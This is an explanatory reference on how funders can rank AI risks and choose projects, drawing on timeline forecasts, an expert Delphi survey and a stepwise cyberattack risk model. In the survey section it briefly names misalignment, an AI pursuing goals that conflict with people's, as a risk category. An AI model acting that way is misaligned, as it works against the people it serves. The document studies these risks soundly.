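Time preference means caring less about a harm simply because it comes later. This is a value judgment, and it differs from caring more about people alive today, since most people who will be alive in thirty years have probably been born already.

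The other is uncertainty about whether the later benefit will arrive. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, points out that another catastrophe may come first, or that unforeseen events may ruin long-term preparations. If the chance of this is 1% a year, a benefit thirty years away keeps 74% of its value even for a funder with no time preference. Thorstad counts ignoring such background risk as another of the common mistakes.

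Separating the size of a harm from the discount for delay prevents double counting. If an expert lowers a consequence rating because the harm is far away, and the funder then discounts it at 3% a year, a harm thirty years off could count for 17% of its full value instead of 41%. The survey should ask how large the harm would be when it occurs, and the funder should choose and publish the discount rate for time preference.

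#### The work that others will do

Funding work on a problem achieves little if someone else would have solved it in time anyway. This is more likely for distant problems because, as Cotton-Barratt says, only people working now can reduce a risk that arrives soon, whereas many others will be able to work on one that arrives later.

He turned this into a model for AI safety. "Soon" meant that AI of roughly human ability would arrive within 20 years, and "later" that it would arrive 20 to 70 years from then. Like 80,000 Hours, he assumed logarithmic returns, in his case because nobody knows how hard the problem is. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1 divided by the total work. The value of work on the soon case, compared with the later case, is the product of three ratios:

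| Ratio | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the soon case to the later case | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| How well today's work fits the problem, soon to later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work the problem will receive, later to soon | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Product | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave eight estimates for the first ratio and five for each of the others. Using the median estimates, work on the near-term case was about three times as valuable as work on the long-term case, even though the near-term case was less than a quarter as likely. But the lowest and highest products of the ratios differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

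Cotton-Barratt also built a second model, in which extra work now attracts more work later and the total keeps growing exponentially. This model replaces the last two ratios with a single ratio, the amount of past work on the later case divided by the amount on the soon case. The median estimate of this ratio was 3. The product is then about 0.66, which makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the soon case. He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and concluded that work on neither case was several orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other.

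#### The adjustments together

The hypothetical steady and delayed harms show how much the adjustments can matter. Suppose both would do the same damage, and research on either would cost the same and prevent the same share of any damage that occurs after it is finished. The research takes two years for the steady harm and eight for the delayed one. The chance that nobody else solves the problem first is 80% for the steady harm and 40% for the delayed one.

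| Each row adds an adjustment to the one above | Steady harm | Delayed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over fifteen years | 26.1% | 65.1% |
| Counting only harm after the research is finished | 22.2% | 38.0% |
| Discounting for time preference at 3% a year | 17.2% | 27.1% |
| Allowing for others solving the problem first | 13.8% | 10.8% |

The delayed harm ranks higher until the last row, which adjusts for the chance that nobody else solves it. It would stay ahead if that chance were above 51% instead of 40%, and experts are unlikely to be able to tell those two figures apart. The adjustment would also be a mistake if experts had already allowed for other people's work when they rated likelihood.

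### How disputed forecasts enter the ranking

The likelihood of a harm that requires more advanced AI depends on when that AI arrives. Suppose two experts agree that a certain capability, once it exists, brings a 10% chance of disaster each year, but one expects it at the start of 2028 and the other in 2050. The first should put the chance of disaster in the ten years from 2027 to 2036 at 61%, and the second at 0%. On the five likelihood bands used earlier to compare items A and B, they would give a 5 and a 1. The average is 3, the band for 1% to 10%, which matches neither expert's estimate.

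When experts disagree only about when an AI capability will arrive, their ratings make it look as if they disagree about how dangerous it is. A survey can avoid this by asking how likely the harm is once the capability exists. The analyst can then apply the same forecast of when the capability will arrive to every item that depends on it, and show how the ranking changes under a different forecast.

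Published forecasts differ enough to change a ranking, though they often concern different milestones. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about AGI. In the survey, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

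The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that the median forecast of the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then compared actual progress with the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

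| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert median | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median in April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, at 75% of the *AI 2027* pace | Automated coder | Mid-2027 |

These dates are consistent because software engineering is only one of the mainly non-physical occupations that the definition of AGI covers. Lifland and colleagues also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. A funder who expects regulation should use later dates.

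There is still a real disagreement. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Ord, reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. That milestone is similar to the panel's AGI, and if anything harder, but he expected it about twenty years sooner. He was also very unsure, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050, so he did not rule out the panel's date.

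The expert panel predicted that, by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a human up to 3.4 hours, with 80% success. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours in May, while the survey was still open. This suggests that the panel was too cautious about near-term progress, but it is little evidence of when AI could do every kind of office work.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. The AI Futures Project responded with an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves itself.) But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community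 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, put the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the fast forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. He says the length of the real research tasks AI can complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's test results would predict. He used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not released enough detail, so his evidence and METR's come from different companies and could both be right.

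The choice of forecast also changes the value of slow research. Ord gives a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world within five years, so a five-year project, such as a book, keeps about 80% of its value even if it would be useless after the transformation. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, a four-year project keeps about half. The expert panel gives an 80% chance of AGI and, if it comes, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. That is roughly a 20% chance overall, so even a thirteen-year project keeps about 80% of its value. The three forecasts define the milestone differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, a funder can support a new research field on the panel's forecast but probably not on Kokotajlo's.

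### One merged list or a budget for each period

A funder can rank near-term and long-term items on one list, or split the budget between the two groups and rank each separately. The argument for one list is that money should go wherever it averts the most harm. Suppose every item costs $5 million and the funder has $20 million. The three near-term items avert $6, $5 and $4 of harm per dollar, and the three long-term items avert $3, $2 and $1. With one list, the funder chooses the best four items and averts $90 million of harm. With two equal budgets, it chooses the best two from each group and averts $80 million.

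A single list also needs no boundary between near-term and long-term items. Cotton-Barratt admits that the boundary he uses is somewhat arbitrary. With separate lists, a harm that could begin in six years might fall on either side, and a program that helps in both periods might get credit for its benefits in only one.

The case for separate budgets is that comparing items across periods depends on much weaker evidence than comparing items within one. Two long-term items may share the same forecast, discount rate and guess about future research, so an error in any of these often raises or lowers both together. The error hardly affects their order on a long-term list, but on a merged list it can move every long-term item above or below every near-term one.

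In a hypothetical case, a funder can pay for four of eight projects. Four are near-term and would avert $8, $6, $4 and $2 of harm per dollar spent. The other four are long-term and would avert the same amounts multiplied by an uncertain factor.

| True value of the factor | Merged list using the right factor | Two near-term and two long-term projects | Merged list using the opposite factor |
|---|---|---|---|
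| 5 | 100% of the best result | 84% | 20% |
| 1/5 | 100% of the best result | 84% | 20% |

In the last column, the funder thinks the factor is 5 when it is really 1/5, or the reverse, and puts all the money into the wrong period. The equal split gives up 16% of the best result to avoid losing 80% of it. Both 5 and 1/5 are well within the range of estimates Cotton-Barratt collected. If the factor is close to 1, the merged list also picks two projects from each period, so the choice between it and the equal split makes no difference.

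Forecasts also change faster than research programs can. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in about three months, which might have reordered a merged list based on his dates. A five-year program needs steady funding. Separate budgets protect slow work from each new forecast, although a funder should still revise the split when the evidence changes a lot.

Several writers favor some division of effort between near-term and long-term cases. Cotton-Barratt suggests a portfolio with separate efforts for each, instead of neglecting one or seeking a single strategy for both. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* makes a similar recommendation because the useful work differs by period, even within one type of risk. For example, if climate change did great damage in the next decade, the likely cause would be unforeseen feedback effects rather than gradual warming from industrial emissions.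 Zvi says a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

A funder who sets separate budgets for near-term and long-term work still has to compare the two to choose the split. An equal split is no more neutral than any other. If few good long-term projects exist, it may lead the funder to pay for weak ones. One compromise is to reserve a minimum for each category and award the rest from a merged list.

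The right split also depends on what other funders do, since extra money usually achieves less in a period that already has plenty. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt thought the field might be investing too little in the case where AI comes soon. In 2026, Ord still wanted governments and academics to prepare more for that case. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Ord agrees such work has special advantages, such as being more concrete and more neglected. But in the Forethought essay, Ord worried that people already working on AI risk might have focused too much on that case and undervalued projects that take five years or more to pay off.

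## Asking for probabilities instead of scores

A single severity rating doesn't show whether an expert is sure of a moderate harm or torn between a trivial one and a catastrophic one. Asking how likely each level of harm is would separate these two opinions. In the Delphi study they published in June 2026, Saeri and colleagues asked experts how likely each level was for 24 AI risks.

### How the study worked

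The 272 experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of those who named a type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. Some volunteered through a public form. Others were among the 826 people approached directly or through colleagues, 20% of whom finished the survey.

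Experts picked the risks they knew about and rated only those. On average, about 96 experts rated each risk, ranging from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This is far more experts per risk than in the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues.

For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over the five severity levels according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. One expert might put 10 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 40 on substantial, 20 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario and once for a scenario with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk.

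The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them. Between rounds, the researchers gave the experts charts of the panel's answers, anonymous comments from other experts and summaries of those comments. The experts could then revise their answers. Reading the comments can help people notice that they have misunderstood a definition. But an AI model wrote at least some of the summaries, and a slanted summary could push the whole panel in the same direction.

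### The main results

Under business as usual, the panel's average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These five had the highest mean severity on the scale of 1 to 5:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
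| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing to build AI and releasing unsafe systems. The intervals come from a bootstrap, so they don't account for mistakes shared by the whole panel.

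The risk categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues chose their list partly because it was designed to keep each risk distinct, but they acknowledge that an AI model helping someone make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. A funder who treats these two categories as separate problems may count some of the same harm twice.

The experts also judged who is most vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. They rated AI users and people affected by AI decisions as the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A funder could use these answers to decide whom a project should involve, but not which project to fund.

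### What averaging the levels hides

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, but the panel put their chances of catastrophe almost five percentage points apart. The two intervals overlap, so this gap could be due to which experts answered. If the two groups of experts were unrelated, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −2 to 12 points. Some experts probably rated both risks, so an analyst could estimate the gap better by comparing each of those experts' two answers in the public data.

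Ranking by the chance of catastrophe would also change the top five. Misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that conflict with people's, is not among the five risks with the highest mean severity. But the panel put its chance of catastrophe at about 17%, well above the 12.8% for false information.

Two invented problems show how much a mean level can hide:

| | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean level | Expected loss |
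|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem E | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.5 | About $0.5 billion |
| Problem P | 37.5% | 0% | 0% | 62.5% | 3.5 | At least $62.5 billion |

If a typical loss is $10 million at level 3, $1 billion at level 4, and $100 billion (the minimum) at level 5, problem P's expected loss is more than 120 times problem E's. Even if every loss from problem E were at the top of its band, problem P's expected loss would be 12 times as large.

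Because the experts gave a probability for every level, an analyst can calculate an expected loss instead of a mean level. If all the harm from dangerous capabilities were financial, a 21.5% chance of losing at least $100 billion would contribute at least $21.5 billion to the expected loss, while the other four levels together would contribute at most $7.9 billion. The ranking would therefore depend mostly on the top level, which has no upper limit. Splitting that level, with cutoffs at $1 trillion and $10 trillion for example, would help more than dividing the lower levels more finely.

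### Severity ranks and top concerns

When all 272 experts chose up to three top concerns from the full list, the category of weapons and cyberattacks came first and power centralization second. Both categories also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance and unsafe use, which covers people trusting or depending on AI too much, came eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity.

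Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen prominent risks outside their own field, or that they may care about things the severity scale doesn't capture. The public data might help test the first explanation, because 111 experts said they had expertise in overreliance. If those experts chose overreliance as a top concern about as often as everyone else did, unfamiliarity with the subject would not explain the difference.

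The question could also have caused some of the gap. An expert might be most concerned about a moderate harm that is almost certain, but an expected-loss calculation would give that harm little weight. A funder who wants to prevent the most harm should use the probability answers, but a disagreement this large is a reason to ask what the scale leaves out.

### What the two scenarios measure

The average chance of catastrophe was lower with pragmatic mitigations, but it stayed above 5% for all 24 risks. It also stayed above 10% for five of them: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. For the risks with enough published figures, the results were:

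| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | About 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | About 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | About 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | About 58% |

The difference between the scenarios shows how much the experts think people could reduce each risk. It helps estimate *s*, the share of harm prevented, in the formula for harm averted per dollar, V = p · c · s / k, but not *k*, the cost. By the experts' estimates, mitigations lower the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. If each catastrophe would cost $100 billion, each reduction averts about $10 billion of expected loss. But if the mitigations for dangerous capabilities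 cost $100 million and those for competitive dynamics cost $5 billion, the former would avert $100 of expected loss per dollar and the latter only $2.

A larger reduction may not mean that a risk is easier to reduce, either. Saeri and colleagues point out that mitigations may already be under way for some risks, and that a higher starting figure has more room to fall. Their data can't separate these explanations. They kept the description of the mitigations short because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored the experts' answers without meaning much to them.

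The mitigations could include precautions that companies already know how to take, so they aren't the same as research. To measure what research adds, a survey would need a third scenario with the same mitigations plus the results of a particular research program. The difference between the second and third scenarios would be the benefit of the research.

### Why the chances of catastrophe are so high

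Experts gave even toxic content and unequal performance across groups a surprisingly high chance, at least 5%, of causing a catastrophe within five years. This is partly because the definition of catastrophe includes a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single large hurricane can cause.

The published severity scale also doesn't make clear whether the loss has to come from one event. One panelist, commenting on false information, estimated that scams cost about $10 billion a year in Australia alone and described $20 billion as the catastrophic level, probably by dividing $100 billion by five years. On this reading, ordinary fraud could add up to a catastrophe, but an expert who had one enormous event in mind would give a much lower probability.

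Another panelist asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. Their example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. The formula looks very harmful compared with a perfect test, but less so if the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance won't cover.

#### Calibration

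A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this for rare events takes a very long record. If an expert correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, there is an 82% chance that none will happen. If the true figure is 0.1%, the chance that none will happen is 98%. Since there will probably be no events in either case, 20 forecasts are too few to reveal a tenfold error.

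Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialize in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting. They cite research showing that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than other experts, especially about their own field. Saeri and colleagues respond that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack.

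They also say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a loose standard, since a forecast of 2% would count as agreeing with a panel average of 20%. The platform question they cite is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which is a far lower death threshold than the panel's but twice the financial threshold. Forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters. The different definitions make it impossible to say how much of the gap comes from poor calibration.

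The ranking would still be right if the experts exaggerated every risk by the same factor, but a different group rated each risk, and some risks have a better record than others. Experts on cybercrime can start from known losses, while experts on misalignment have no past catastrophe to compare with. The panel disagreed more about risks without such a record, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, so its ranking is less reliable for comparing one of these with fraud than for comparing fraud with another familiar crime.

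#### Precision and the 10% line

A figure such as 21.5% looks more exact than the judgment behind it. Saeri and colleagues say their percentages summarize what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies. They use 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, and say that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below it.

The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that most established frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require action to reduce it. In the press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), co-author Neil Thompson makes the same point by comparing AI with nuclear power and aviation. But safety limits in those industries usually apply to specific accidents and draw on long records or detailed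 engineering models. The published percentages also don't distinguish between a million deaths and a $100 billion loss. If the panel's figures were ten times too high, a 2% chance of a million deaths would still be alarming, but a 2% chance of a $100 billion loss would be much less so.

#### The burden on experts

Probabilities take more work than single ratings. For each risk, an expert had to give probabilities for five severity levels in each of two scenarios, then rate the vulnerability and responsibility of seven groups and the vulnerability of 14 industries. That is up to 38 numbers per risk, or 304 for someone who rated eight risks, about the average number. To save time in later rounds, the researchers pre-filled each expert's previous answers. They also chose not to add a severity level to close the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, because they thought it would demand too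 much of the experts.

A funder could ask experts only for the probabilities of a few clearly defined outcomes under two scenarios. That would be enough to estimate expected harm and how much it could fall. Questions about industries and responsibilities could go in a separate survey.

### How the press and others read the results

On average, the expert panel gave a probability of about 20% that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) misreported this as one in five scientists thinking that AI could develop such capabilities.

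The average probability doesn't show how many experts are worried. If 15 out of 100 experts gave a 90% chance of catastrophe and the other 85 gave 9.4%, the average would be 21.5%, although most of the panel would be below 10%. The spread of answers matters here because Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Their own interactive chart, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, describes the results as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", although the experts were dividing points among five levels.

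Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". This description leaves out purely financial catastrophes. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* called the threshold for catastrophe deliberately high, though $100 billion may not be as high a bar as a million deaths. It also usefully argued that governments tend to act quickly on cybersecurity and much more slowly on fairness, labor and the concentration of power. TechTarget quoted Andrew Gamino-Cheong, who co-founded an AI governance company and is one of the study's many co-authors.

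Detailed outside criticism of the method is harder to find. In June, Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* presented the study on the Effective Altruism Forum. A saved copy of his post listed no comments on the version at LessWrong, another forum where people discuss AI risk.

GlobeNewswire reports that the researchers warn against combining the 24 probabilities into one chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, because the categories overlap and one catastrophe could lead to another. With the published figures where they are available and the lowest possible values elsewhere, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 94% if the risks were independent, but could be little more than 20% if they overlapped as much as possible.

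Under business as usual, the expected number of categories that cause a catastrophe by late 2030 is at least 2.5 out of 24. This number is the sum of the categories' probabilities, so it doesn't depend on how the risks are linked. If none of the 24 had caused a catastrophe by then, that would be some evidence that the panel's probabilities were too high, but only weak evidence if the risks are closely linked, because no catastrophes would then be the most likely result.

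### Modeling a risk step by step

Another approach is to break a risk into stages and ask experts about each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, developed at SaferAI and tested mainly on cyberattacks. The method starts with an estimate of the risk without AI, so it also answers the panelist's question about harm that would happen anyway.

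The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The lists that Murray and colleagues used give 560 combinations, which they narrowed down using past attacks, plausibility and the ways AI could help.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the stages of an attack and the damage from a successful one.
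3. Estimate each quantity without AI, using historical data where possible.
4. Choose evidence of what AI models can do, usually their results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

For a simple scenario in which every stage has to succeed, the yearly damage is:

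damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of passing every stage × damage per success

An invented ransomware scenario shows how this works. Fifty criminal groups try to break into company networks, lock the files and make the victims pay:

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and a new defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of breaking in | 50% | 50% | 50% |
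| Chance of locking the files | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Successful attacks per year | 20 | 45 | 22.5 |
| Damage at $2 million each | $40 million | $90 million | $45 million |

AI adds $50 million of damage a year, and the new defense, perhaps a better way to restore files, averts $45 million a year. If it costs $15 million to develop and works for three years, it averts $9 of damage per dollar spent. Halving the chance of any one of the three stages would avert the same amount of damage, so the best target for further research is the stage that costs the least to make harder.

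Blocking one route helps less when attackers have others. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries both has a 19% chance of succeeding, and completely blocking one route lowers that to 10%. With ten such routes, blocking one lowers the chance only from 65% to 61%.

#### Eliciting and combining the estimates

Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method in which experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group and answer again. For each quantity, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them, a format meant to reduce overconfidence. Because experts may have little practice with probabilities, the researchers also offered calibration exercises and had superforecasters question the experts' reasoning. To test whether one reviewer was paying attention,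 they changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three.

The simulation draws a value for every quantity from its range of plausible values, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution, so a funder can read off, for example, the chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. Each run uses one expert's estimates throughout, because experts who are pessimistic about one stage may be pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert gives both stages of an attack a 50% chance and another gives both 10%. Their chances of a successful attack are 25% and 1%, which average 13%. Averaging the two experts' estimates for each stage first and then multiplying would give only 9%.

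#### Limits of the models

Murray and colleagues say their detailed model probably underestimates total damage when a few attacks cause most of it, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not how much individual attacks vary. They recommend modeling such extreme losses separately. They also assume that the number of attackers is unrelated to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more criminals.

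Finer stages make each question easier to answer but can leave out routes that nobody thought of. The researchers favored scenarios with historical precedents, arguing that this was reasonable because they were looking only about a year ahead. Relying on precedents is a more serious problem for a funder interested in loss of control, which has no baseline without AI and little history to draw on. The researchers don't claim that the method works for gradual harms such as job losses.

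It is also slow, because one risk model takes experts up to a month of part-time work and a risk as broad as "weapons and cyberattacks" would need many models. To save time, the researchers tried having an AI model play five cybersecurity experts. Its answers closely followed those of one of two human groups, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the AI or that group was right.

The main advantage over a panel's overall probability is that other people can check parts of the model before a catastrophe happens. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers. One of their models already predicts many more double-extortion attacks, in which criminals both lock and steal a victim's files, once AI models can solve nearly all of the BountyBench benchmark. They expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cyberattacks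 to notice.

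## From a ranking to a set of funded projects

A funder who pays for projects from the top of the list until the budget runs out can waste money, even with perfect estimates of how much harm each project would avert. In an invented example, a funder has $20 million and four projects to choose from. Harm is measured in units, each of which could be $1 million of expected damage.

| | Harm averted | Cost | Harm averted per $1 million |
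|---|---|---|---|
| Project P | 60 units | $20 million | 3.0 |
| Project Q | 35 units | $8 million | 4.4 |
| Project R | 30 units | $7 million | 4.3 |
| Project S | 15 units | $5 million | 3.0 |

If the funder ranks the projects by total benefit, P comes first and takes the whole budget, averting 60 units. Ranking by benefit per dollar puts Q and R first. Together they cost $15 million, which leaves exactly enough for S, and the three avert 80 units. P would have to avert a third more than expected to match them.

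Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, because it resembles choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Benefit per dollar is the quantity V from the start of this reference, and ranking projects by it usually gives a good solution.

The ratio rule can fail when projects are large and can't be split. Suppose a funder has $20 million to spend on three projects. One costs $12 million and averts 60 units, and the other two cost $10 million and avert 45 units each. The first has the best ratio, 5.0 units per million dollars against 4.5, but funding it leaves $8 million, which is too little for either of the others. The funder averts 60 units, when the two cheaper projects would have averted 90.

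The rule never loses more than the benefit of the first project that doesn't fit, because it would be optimal if the funder could fund part of that project. The loss is therefore small when each grant is a small part of the budget. Grants from the Alignment Project, for example, averaged less than 2% of its total funding. A funder choosing among a few large projects should compare combinations of projects instead. Twenty projects have about a million combinations, which an ordinary computer can check in seconds. Saving leftover money for the next round also reduces the loss.

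### Difficulty as a cost and a chance

Project Q could turn out to be harder than expected in two ways. If its chance of success is half what the funder thought, it averts 17.5 units for $8 million. If it costs twice as much, it averts 35 units for $16 million. Its benefit per dollar falls to 2.2 in both cases, but the best way to spend $20 million differs:

| | Q, R and S | R and S | P |
|---|---|---|---|
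| Q has half the chance of success | **62.5 units** | 45 units | 60 units |
| Q costs twice as much | Over budget | 45 units | **60 units** |

A funder who took a point off Q's total score for difficulty would treat the two cases as the same. With an ordinary summed score, the deduction would also be the same size for every project, although halving the chance of success takes 30 units from P and only 7.5 from S. Logarithmic ratings avoid that second problem because each point stands for a fixed factor. But their sum gives only the benefit per dollar, and the funder still needs each project's cost to see which projects fit the budget.

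The funder therefore needs separate estimates of the cost and the chance of success. O'Brien and colleagues fixed the cost at $10 million, which makes the answers easier to compare but gives each research area's value only at that cost.

### Two lists of AI security priorities

Gekker and colleagues published separate lists of the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security. The two rankings behind these lists have almost nothing in common, and only one of the 68 projects was in the top ten on both. That project, to develop ways of assessing and auditing the security of AI companies and systems, came eighth on importance and second on cost-effectiveness.

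If the two rankings were unrelated, the top tens would share about 1.5 projects on average (10 × 10 / 68). The actual overlap of one is close to that, even though importance is part of the cost-effectiveness formula.

The overlap looks different in the published lists, which share two entries. The auditing project is not one of them, because Gekker and colleagues put it only on the importance list. One shared entry, on sharing information about threats and incidents, combines three of the original projects. It is on the importance list because of two of those projects and on the cost-effectiveness list because of the third. The other shared entry, a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, ranked 11th on importance and entered the top ten only after the merger freed a place.

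The account of the method also says that two projects were in both top tens, but the published scores support only one. The final count of 18 projects agrees with the scores. Two top tens with one project in common contain 19 projects. Merging three of these into one left 17, and the authors then added government background checks for AI company staff, which had come 11th on cost-effectiveness.

A funder who read only the cost-effectiveness list would miss the project that ranked second on cost-effectiveness. The authors' disclosure links this project, among others, to services sold by Irregular, which helped design the workshop. Ratings from a second panel would therefore be useful before a funder relied on the project's high score.

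Neither list can be turned directly into a budget. Gekker and colleagues define cost as effort, which includes money, organizational complexity and the need for coordination. Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the combined figure for effort and existing work, which is about 4 for the public hub for security guidance and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. These numbers have no dollar equivalent, so a funder can't tell from them whether confidential computing would cost $20 million or $2 billion.

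The entries are also too broad to fund as single projects. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI systems would need several US government departments to agree, which no private funder could bring about. But the agenda suggests that think tanks could first work out how the government might respond to different kinds of attack. A private funder could afford that work, and its value per dollar might be much higher than the whole strategy's score would imply. Irregular says no single actor can take on all the most important priorities, which is another reason to score the affordable parts separately.

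### Projects that overlap or depend on one another

Adding up the benefits of several projects assumes that each would achieve the same amount without the others. Suppose projects Q and R both protect companies from the same attackers, and their combined 65 units count 25 units of harm twice because either project would prevent it alone. Q, R and S then avert 55 units instead of 80, and the funder should choose P instead. The same is true for any overlap above 20 units.

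For two defenses against the same attacks, the combined effect is easy to calculate if their failures are unrelated. If one stops 60% of attacks and the other stops 50%, together they stop:

1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%

The second defense alone would prevent half of the attacks, but it adds only 20 percentage points when the first is in place. A funder who has paid for the first should use the lower figure when deciding whether to fund the second.

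In the AI security agenda, the value of funding confidential computing probably depends on whether a tamper-proof hardware module is also funded, because both would protect model weights from theft. Both are in the top ten on importance, but the experts rated each project separately, so the scores don't show how much the second would add to the first. It might add little if both stop the same thieves, or a lot if thieves who get past one would be stopped by the other.

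Some projects depend on others to be effective. For example, a hypothetical security standard might cost $2 million and prevent no harm by itself. An auditing program might cost $4 million and avert 30 units of harm with the standard, but only 6 without it, because auditors would have nothing definite to check. Scored separately, both look like poor investments, since even the auditing program averts only 1.5 units per $1 million. Together they avert 5 units per $1 million, more than any of the four original projects.

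A simple remedy is to list the pair as a third item beside the two separate projects and let the funder choose only one of the three. A long list has too many pairs to estimate, but experts could name the few that matter most. The agenda's shared vocabulary for AI security may be a real example, since its benefit would come mostly through other people's work.

### Diminishing returns and money already in the field

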